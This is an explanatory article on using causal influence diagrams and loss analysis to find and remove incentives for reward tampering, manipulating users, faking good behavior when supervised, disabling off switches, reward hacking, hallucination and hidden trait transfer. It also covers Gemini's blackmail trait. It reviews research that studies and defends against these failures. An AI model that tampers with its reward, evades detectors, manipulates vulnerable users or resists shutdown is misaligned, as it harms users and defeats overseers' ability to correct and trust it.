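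## What can a causal influence diagram show about an objective?

A causal influence diagram records only which things affect which, so it requires no measurements, unlike Apollo Research's toy model, which can't forecast anything without several measured success rates. The diagram is sometimes enough to prove that an objective gives a system no incentive to influence a particular thing, such as its users' opinions or the program that computes its reward.

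### Three kinds of node

Squares in the diagram represent the system's decisions. Diamonds represent utilities, which here means rewards. Circles, called chance nodes, represent everything else that matters.

An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing may affect another. An arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the system has that information when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a new node for each time step. An auditor should check the missing arrows most carefully, because leaving out an arrow rules out a direct effect, while drawing one only allows for it.

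### A recommender that earns a point per click

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests, without changing the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get.

The posts are the decision and the clicks are the reward. Three circles stand for the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. An information link runs from the model to the decision. One arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, and another runs from the posts to the user's later opinions, with a third from those opinions to the clicks. The system can therefore gain clicks by showing what the user already likes or by changing what the user likes.

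The second route creates what Everitt, Carey and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. Take an optimal policy and ask what would happen to the expected reward if one variable, X, took the value it would have had under a different decision d, while the system's actual decision stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

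where U is the total reward and both averages are conditional on what the system knew when it chose.

A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. The paper proves that some choice of numbers creates the incentive whenever such a path exists, and that no choice can create it otherwise.

The user's later opinions are on a path from the posts to the reward, but the original opinions are not, because no arrow leads to them from the posts. In an older version of the theory, a variable only had to affect the reward to count as an incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that, by this test, a chess program has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about.

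To remove the incentive, the designers can replace actual clicks with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks by choosing posts the user would like. The fix works only if the predictions reflect the user's original preferences. If the prediction model is trained on people whose tastes earlier posts have already shifted, those shifts affect the reward again. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

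### A path is not yet a behavior

Suppose the recommender chooses one post today and collects clicks today and tomorrow. A cooking post has a 60% chance of a click today and does not change the user's tastes, so tomorrow's chance is also 60%. An inflammatory post has a 50% chance today and changes the user's tastes. The table shows three possible effects of that change.

| Chance of a click tomorrow after the inflammatory post | Expected clicks, cooking | Expected clicks, inflammatory | Control incentive on tastes? | Best post |
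|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.20 | 1.10 | No | Cooking |
| 65% | 1.20 | 1.15 | Yes | Cooking |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes | Inflammatory |

The diagram is the same in all three rows. In the second row, the incentive exists because the new tastes add 0.05 clicks tomorrow, but the inflammatory post loses 0.10 clicks today, so it isn't worth showing. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't compare the strengths of different incentives. If the designers instead reward clicks predicted from the original tastes, the inflammatory post scores 1.10 in every row and never has the highest score.

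Even when every number in the diagram is specified, more than one policy may be optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer who prefers either comedy or drama but will also watch anything addictive. A recommender that knows the viewer's preference can get the full reward either by satisfying it or by showing only addictive videos. Ward and colleagues therefore define a system's intentions by how its behavior would change if the situation were different, for instance if addictive videos didn't tempt the viewer.

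### Systems that change their own reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to study systems that interfere with the process that rewards them. It distinguishes between changing the reward function and feeding it false information.

Their example of the first is a robot on a small grid that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two tiles hold the reward settings, one for diamonds and one for rocks. Each setting makes its object count as +1 or −1, and the robot flips it by standing on the tile. The settings start out wrong, in favor of rocks, but the user corrects them if the robot passes by. The optimal policy for ordinary reinforcement learning is to set both to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In the diagram, a path runs from the robot's action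 through the next step's settings to the next reward.

One fix, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, is for the robot to judge its plans at each step by its current settings. Changing the later settings then doesn't directly improve a plan's score. But the diagram shows that a longer path remains. Tomorrow's settings determine tomorrow's actions, which move the rocks, and today's settings score the result. If the robot takes this into account, it has an incentive to keep its current settings. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

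Everitt, Hutter and colleagues remove that path too, by having the robot plan as if its current settings would govern all its future actions. This assumption is false, but it leaves the robot with no incentive to avoid the user or touch the settings, and the robot collects diamonds. However, it also has no incentive to protect its settings from accidents.

Alternatively, the system can treat the user's feedback as evidence about the user's true preferences and optimize for those preferences. Its only remaining incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually good, but a system could get more information by forcefully interrogating the user. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to true preferences, because those preferences never appear in the data. A variant avoids this requirement by using the reward function that the user would have chosen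 if the system had followed some fixed, harmless policy.

A system that tampers with its input leaves the reward function intact but feeds it misleading information. The robot might in effect tape a picture of a diamond to its camera, or a self-driving car might exploit a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the system's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that can predict what it will see once the picture is gone has beliefs that track the real diamonds. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly.

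All of these results depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. For example, the planning fix assumes that the reward settings have no direct effect on the world. If others could read the settings, the system might gain by changing them to appear more cooperative. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write that such assumptions "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling". They left it to later work to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them.

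### Scoring a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their method has two parts. The first replaces ordinary reward with approval, a score that a supervisor gives to an action. This score already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so training can treat each step separately, without adding up later rewards.

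The second part is to choose two actions independently from the policy, carry out one of them, and ask the supervisor to score the other. Call the second one k and its true score δ(k). Suppose the action that the system carries out corrupts the score by an amount c. The average training step is then proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c)·∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)·∇log π(k)] + E[c]·E[∇log π(k)].

The last term is a product of two averages because the system chose the actions independently. One of those averages, E[∇log π(k)], is zero because probabilities add up to one, so the corruption cancels on average.

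Suppose a system chooses equally often between working, which has a true score of 1, and pressing a button, which has a true score of 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the system receives. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and pressing scores 10. With decoupling, the system presses the button half the time, whichever action the question is about, so questions about working average 6 and questions about pressing average 5, which preserves the true difference of one point.

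The experiment used a simulated 3D world in which a player gathers apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so the player could change the feedback by pushing a block. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. The experiment tested two kinds of learning algorithm: policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

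| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the player could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

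The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental bumps. Most of the improvement came with approval alone, because a player trained one step at a time has no incentive to look for chances to tamper. The approval-trained players tampered only when they came across a block on the way to the apples, and decoupling prevented much of this tampering. The detector had caught all tampering by a player that had not trained against it, but the player that had trained against it learned to evade detection.

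Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had described the incentive more than a year earlier, so they predicted the tampering under ordinary reward in advance. The prediction was fairly safe, since the researchers had put the blocks within the player's reach. The result shows that a neural network can learn to follow such a path when one exists, but not how often real training contains one. Most of the figures average only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, a better supervisor than most developers will have.

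The derivation also assumes that the diagram has no arrow from the question to the corruption. If the button added 10 points only to questions about pressing the button, those questions would average 5 points and questions about working would average 1, so training would reinforce pressing. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and it does not strictly hold in their own 3D world.

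### Limiting optimization across steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies the first half of this method to multi-step reward hacking. Training optimizes each step only for its own score, and an overseer who looks further ahead supplies the approval.

Suppose a model writes tests in one step and a program in the next, and earns reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the first step, so it reinforces writing easy tests. In the diagram, this incentive appears as a path from the tests through the program's result to the reward. Myopic training removes this path by scoring the first step independently of what happens in the second. The tests then score well only if the overseer thinks they are good. But the model also can't learn a useful strategy from its later success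 if the overseer doesn't see why the strategy is useful.

The team designed environments for test-driven software development, loan applications and a gridworld, and concluded that the method can mitigate multi-step reward hacking. As with the blocks, these environments test whether a fix works against a kind of path the researchers already had in mind, not whether they could find an unknown one.

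### The same situation, four algorithms

An incentive in the diagram matters only if the learning algorithm responds to it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) presents separate diagrams for what different algorithms optimize, and these can differ from the diagram of the world.

In the main experiment, a program chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation or 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw earns 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. If the program chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program loses 3 points.

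Q-learning learns as if its chosen actions were always carried out, so its diagram has no path through the supervisor. The same is true of one version of Sarsa, a related algorithm. A second version accounts for interventions in later steps but not in the current one, so it has an incentive to avoid supervised situations but none to fake good behavior in them. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward, have both incentives.

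| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Sarsa, first version | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Sarsa, second version | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 3 |

The results matched the theory in all 100 runs of each algorithm. This is a sharper test than the one with the blocks, because the diagrams predicted different behavior from different algorithms in the same environment. In 2017, Leike and colleagues had found that Q-learning ignored such interventions and Sarsa did not, and suggested that the difference was whether an algorithm learns from its own current policy. The new results count against that explanation, because both versions of Sarsa learn this way but only one took the interventions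 into account. But the environment had just three situations, and the paper's convergence proofs cover only Q-learning and Sarsa in programs that store a separate value for each action, which language models don't do.

Ignoring interventions is not always good. The algorithms that left an off switch alone in another test also drank whisky that made their later moves erratic, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

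### Incentives that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that make their task easier by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender might do this by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive present if the behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive were absent.

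In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current score by half a point but raises its score in the next round by a full point. Training counts only the current round, so the learner should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often cooperated, even though the reward had not changed. A learner that cooperated in the last round has a better score in this one, so the selection step is more likely to copy it. Q-learning could fail even without this selection, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that usually cooperates gets most of its data from the good rounds that follow its own cooperation,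 so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

The researchers built these tests to contain the incentive so that they could compare algorithms. They also built a simulated news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The researchers tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that they wouldn't benefit from their own earlier influence. This largely fixed the problem in the first tests but not in the recommender.

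### Objectives that ignore one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, brought many of these fixes under one method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political views may be. Instead of trying to write that reward, the designers score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. The score is

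U(action a, with Z as it would be under the default),

where Z is the delicate part. No path can now run from the action through Z to the score. A frozen model of users' preferences is a special case, and so are judging the future by today's reward settings and decoupled approval.

In a small example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short one earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route. After ordinary training, the robot pushes the person into a river to get past. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the robot scores the short route as if the person were still there, so it takes the long route. If the person has already ended up in the river by accident, it takes the short route. The method removes the incentive to move the person without creating an incentive to protect them.

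The path-specific objective was also tested in 100 runs of the recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues. Users' interests drifted more slowly, and the recommender stayed about as accurate. Moving learners between environments reduced drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommender more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows the same topics more often. The path-specific objective didn't stop the drift completely. Even random recommendations caused some, since the simulated users always became more interested in the topics they were shown.

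Once the path is removed, the system no longer gains from changing people's tastes, but it may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they admit that stability is hard to prove. Someone also has to estimate how the delicate part would have developed under the default. Beyond a single step, experiments can't settle that without further assumptions.

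### Models that targeted vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studies language models rather than toy recommenders. Models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical use, reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

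The recommender diagram can explain the manipulation, but it has no node for how easily a user is manipulated. Adding that node, with an information link from it to the decision, lets the diagram explain the targeting too. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. An honest answer gets approval from 70% of users in each group, while a manipulative one gets it from 95% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the rest. Manipulating everyone lowers average approval from 70% to 21.5%, while manipulating only the vulnerable users raises it to 70.5%. The optimal policy therefore targets them, however rare they are. A developer who looked only at the average would see a rise of half a percentage point.

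Of these experiments, this one comes closest to confirming a forecast about language models. Uesato and colleagues had warned four years earlier that an assistant trained on user satisfaction might learn to make its users easier to satisfy. But the forecast was only that influencing users could increase reward, and the researchers in this experiment had simulated some users for whom it did. No diagram can show how often or how strongly real users reward manipulation.

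### Who draws the arrows?

The main objection to the method is that the auditor has to suspect a causal influence before drawing an arrow for it. In the *SimHack* experiments, for example, a model could write its own version of the function that tested its code. An auditor who hadn't thought of this would have drawn no arrow from the answer to the test function. Their proof that the model had no incentive to replace the function would have been valid only for that incorrect diagram.

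Everitt, Carey and colleagues concede that the auditor must know the causal relationships, but reply that these often follow directly from design choices. A designer who chooses to reward clicks, for example, knows that clicks affect the reward. This answer is reasonable for the parts of a system that the designers built, but less so for how users react or what a model can do to its surroundings.

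An auditor can also be cautious and draw every arrow that might exist, since only a missing arrow can give false reassurance. But extra arrows can cause false alarms, and a diagram with too many of them flags everything and is useless. A sensible compromise is to leave out an arrow only for a specific reason, such as a file permission that stops the model from editing its tests. A colleague can then check the list of reasons.

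The diagrams are probably more useful for checking a proposed fix than for discovering an exploit. In the example of the robot that avoided its user, Schmidhuber's fix had closed the obvious path, and the diagram showed the one that remained.

Recent work mostly uses the diagrams as a shared language. Friedl and colleagues used them to state precisely the problem of training an honest reporter. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, a 2026 paper on the underlying models, lists other applications, including recommenders that don't polarize their users and formal definitions of honesty, deception and manipulation. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it takes the causal graph as given. Su instead aims to design new incentives for personal assistants.

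*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model draw the diagram. Before acting, the model maps its possible actions, its goals and the relevant outside factors, and it revises the diagram as it sees what happens. The method is meant to make the model's own decisions safer, but an auditor could also use a language model to suggest arrows the team had missed.

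## Which shortcuts do fine-tuning losses and grading rules reward?

A causal influence diagram reveals little about supervised fine-tuning, because people or other models write the example answers before training starts and the trained model cannot change them. The loss measures only how well the model reproduces those answers. It can still reward some unwanted behavior, because a model can reproduce the confidence of an answer without having the knowledge behind it.

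### Copying answers without the knowledge

Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the share of its training answers that are y. The average loss is

−Σ p(y)·log π(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖π),

where H(p), the entropy of the examples, is the same for every model. The KL is zero only when π equals p, so the optimal policy gives each answer exactly as often as the examples do. If 30% of the examples repeat a popular myth, the optimal policy repeats it 30% of the time.

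Now suppose the prompts ask for the birthdays of people who don't appear in the model's earlier training data. In 90% of the examples the answer is a date, and in 10% it is "I don't know". If the model can't tell these people apart, its loss is lowest, at about 5.6, when it gives a date 90% of the time and spreads its guesses evenly over the year. It then gives the correct date about once in 400 tries. A model that answers "I don't know" 99% of the time has a loss of about 9.5.

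A large model can lower its loss by memorizing the birthdays in the training examples, but that doesn't help it with anyone else's birthday. The loss doesn't depend on the model's answers to prompts outside the training set, so those answers depend on how the model generalizes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the same loss in pretraining, where a model learns from a vast body of text. They call a plausible falsehood a hallucination. Their proof starts from the idea that a model can double as a classifier, by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. If no classifier can separate true birthdays from false ones, the model must sometimes generate false ones. The bound is

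error rate ≥ 2·(misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the training text and the model's own output fall among the statements that the model rates as likely. If the two differ, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so training tends to make δ small.

For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound can be estimated from the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

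Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers could answer "I don't know" to every other question and never be wrong. It would be a badly calibrated model of text and have a high loss, so the theorem describes a drawback of minimizing this particular loss well.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The copying argument suggests that fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't already learned will teach it to state things it hasn't learned. Researchers had often conjectured this, and *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested it. They fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained new facts. The models learned those examples much more slowly than examples that agreed with what they had already learned, and their tendency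 to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned the new facts.

This confirms the direction of the effect that was predicted in advance, but the timing fits the explanation less well. The harm came as the model memorized the new facts, and Kalai and colleagues note that hallucinations in these experiments could even fall at first. If the harm came from imitating answers that the model couldn't yet know, it should have appeared early, while the facts were still unfamiliar.

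A later result may explain the delay. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns new answers, the words in them also become much more likely in unrelated contexts. A model can't overuse a new fact until it has learned it. Such overuse would be a different fault from a habit of guessing, and the formula for the optimum doesn't predict it.

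In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the copying argument. They found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers given in its unfamiliar training examples. Developers can therefore change how the model responds when it lacks knowledge by relabeling those examples, for instance with "I don't know". The same applies to reward models, whose hallucinations can undermine reinforcement learning for factual accuracy. By controlling how the reward model erred on unfamiliar material, Kang and colleagues trained models that wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries.

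Relabeling is difficult in practice because a developer must first find out what the model knows. An example that is unfamiliar to one model may be familiar to another, so the developer can't tell from the dataset alone which answers to change.

### A guess never scores below a blank

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher average score whenever p is above zero.

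A penalty of c points for each error changes the average to p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). Setting c = t/(1 − t) makes this threshold exactly t. To discourage answers below 75% confidence, the penalty has to be 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but that would put the threshold at 67%, and their own formula gives 3.)

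| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why hallucinations persist after post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer with some made-up content. A model that always guesses will therefore beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

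"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding another hallucination benchmark would not help much, because the others would still reward guessing. It proposes penalizing wrong answers in the main benchmarks and stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. Answering only when confidence exceeds t is then the best rule under every penalty, whereas with a hidden threshold a cautious model scores higher under one penalty and a bold model under another.

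### How much does grading explain?

The arithmetic is not in dispute, and exam boards have used it for decades. The older SAT deducted points for wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exam still does. But Kalai and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why language models hallucinate after the hallucinations had already been observed, and they did not test the explanation by training a model under different grading rules.

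One gap in the argument is that a benchmark isn't a training objective. Its incentive reaches a model only if developers choose data, rewards or checkpoints that raise the score. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) says that almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning have rewarded only correct answers, so those models do train directly on the rule in the table's second column.

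The size of the incentive matters too. Guessing a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so right-or-wrong grading barely favors the guess over a blank. The made-up birthday probably comes more from copying, or from a habit formed on questions where guesses are more likely to be right. Still, under this grading rule, training never discourages the guess.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their framework. It counts any answer with a falsehood as an error, although a biography can contain one false claim or ten, and some errors matter far more than others. A user's question may also be ambiguous. A model can express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question, but the framework grades answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know". They consider it impractical to set penalties according to real harm, since the harm depends on the user and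 the task. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the grading still rewards guessing when the search fails.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to let the model answer every question, make it state its confidence, and score both. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The best-known proper rule, the Brier score (1950), penalizes a forecast by the square of its error.

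Damani and colleagues added it to the usual reward. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is a − (q − a)². For an answer with a true chance p of being right, this averages

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model scores best by stating its real chance of being right. It then scores p², which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

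Some proper scoring rules can still reward deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p + p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p) on average. That is −0.19 when p is 0.5, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The absurd answer earns more whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Rewarding calibration alone has a similar flaw, because a model that is always wrong and always states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues proved that rules with a bounded penalty, such as Brier's, avoid the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

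They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, once on mathematics and once on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, same task | Calibration error, other tasks |
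|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On the task it was trained on, the model achieved most of the improvement the theory predicted, with almost no loss in accuracy. Prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty helped little by itself. The model trained only on correctness still had an error of 0.34 with that prompt, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without it. This is good evidence that the reward caused the improvement.

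On unfamiliar tasks, stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. The model's confidences in several incompatible answers also sometimes added up to well over 100%. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it describes the optimum on the questions scored during training. A separate network trained to judge the ordinary model's answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but it requires running two large models.

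The new reward still favors answering over staying silent, even when the model is probably wrong. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average, which is more than zero, so the model should give it and attach a low confidence. That protects readers only if they notice the confidence number.

### A taste for owls, passed on in numbers

Copying can also transmit traits that nobody can see in the examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student then tended to say the owl. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also appeared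 when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small training step moves the teacher's by d. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs on some set of prompts, which can be about anything. The teacher's outputs on those prompts change by J·d. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is η·JᵀJ·d, where η is a small positive number. The dot product of the two steps is

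d · (η·JᵀJ·d) = η·‖J·d‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at right angles to the teacher's step if the teacher's outputs on those prompts didn't change. If the teacher's step lowered some loss by following its gradient, a small enough student step won't raise that loss, even though the student never trains on it.

A model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this works. Let its fondness for owls be u + v and its output on number prompts be 2u + v, with both parameters starting at 0. Training the teacher to like owls moves its parameters to (1, 1), which changes its number output to 3. The student also starts at (0, 0) and is trained only on that number output. A training step that moves the student's number output halfway to 3 moves its parameters to (0.6, 0.3), which raises its fondness for owls to 0.9. If the student were a different model, whose fondness for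 owls is v − u, the same step on the same data would lower its fondness to −0.3.

Cloud and colleagues observed a surprising result before they proved the theorem that explains it, and they published the two together. An auditor could have derived the theorem before anyone observed the effect, because the algebra is short and developers had been training models on other models' outputs for a decade. Cloud and colleagues also checked that the theorem applied beyond language models. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits by training only to match a teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

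The theorem doesn't exactly fit the owl experiment, because it assumes that training has changed the teacher's parameters, and a teacher that has only been told to love owls has the same parameters as the student. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with fine-tuned teachers, which the theorem describes better.

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for the prompted case. They found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of values added to the model's internal activity. Removing that vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and the student learned a similar vector. The vector's effect on the untrained model also helps predict transfer. Across 16 animals, the more strongly a vector shifted the untrained model's preference for an animal, the more the student tended to acquire that preference in training. Preferences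 for the four animals whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer.

### A fragile effect or a general one?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubted that the effect was robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, whose size is set by their rank, and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the surrounding text. One student named the wolf 50% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%.

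Part of that fragility came from the training settings. Feng's *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) reports that transfer occurs at every rank, and when training all the parameters, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. With a suitable learning rate, low ranks needed only 10,000 examples. That many examples had no effect at any learning rate at the highest rank tested or when training all the parameters. With 250,000 examples, the trait transferred at every rank, but training all the parameters came close only as the number of examples grew toward a million. Repeating the same examples was a poor substitute for new ones. DPO on pairs of number lists also passed on the trait.

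The dispute about different models matters more for the theorem. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models, as the toy example would suggest. Many researchers concluded that shared starting parameters were necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are, because the teacher works almost like a random network when it generates the data, so only a student with the same internal structure can recover the trait from the numbers.

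But the theorem shows only that a shared initialization is sufficient. Brockers and colleagues gave the student in the digit experiment new random hidden layers, and even a different architecture, and it still learned to recognize digits, though it needed output layers compatible with the teacher's.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between small language models that differed in their starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. With number lists, the transfer was usually much weaker. Among Pythia models, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, it did so in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8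 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed such long training that the student's general language ability suffered.

Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage under another kind of training, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. The trait passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This may be partly because the teacher's probabilities include the names of animals even where the text never mentions one. Excluding those names from the loss sharply reduced transfer. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so an audit can't rule out hidden transfer just because the teacher and student are different models.

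### Traits that survived filtering

Developers usually try to keep a bad trait out of a model by deleting the training examples that show it. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that this worked poorly for Gemini. A companion post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, had traced most of the model's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

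The researchers focused on two Gemini traits: doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo, an open model, and changed only the source of the answers. Both traits appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared when the researchers used Olmo's original training answers or new ones from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

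They then traced date confusion to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and blackmail to the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed each trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

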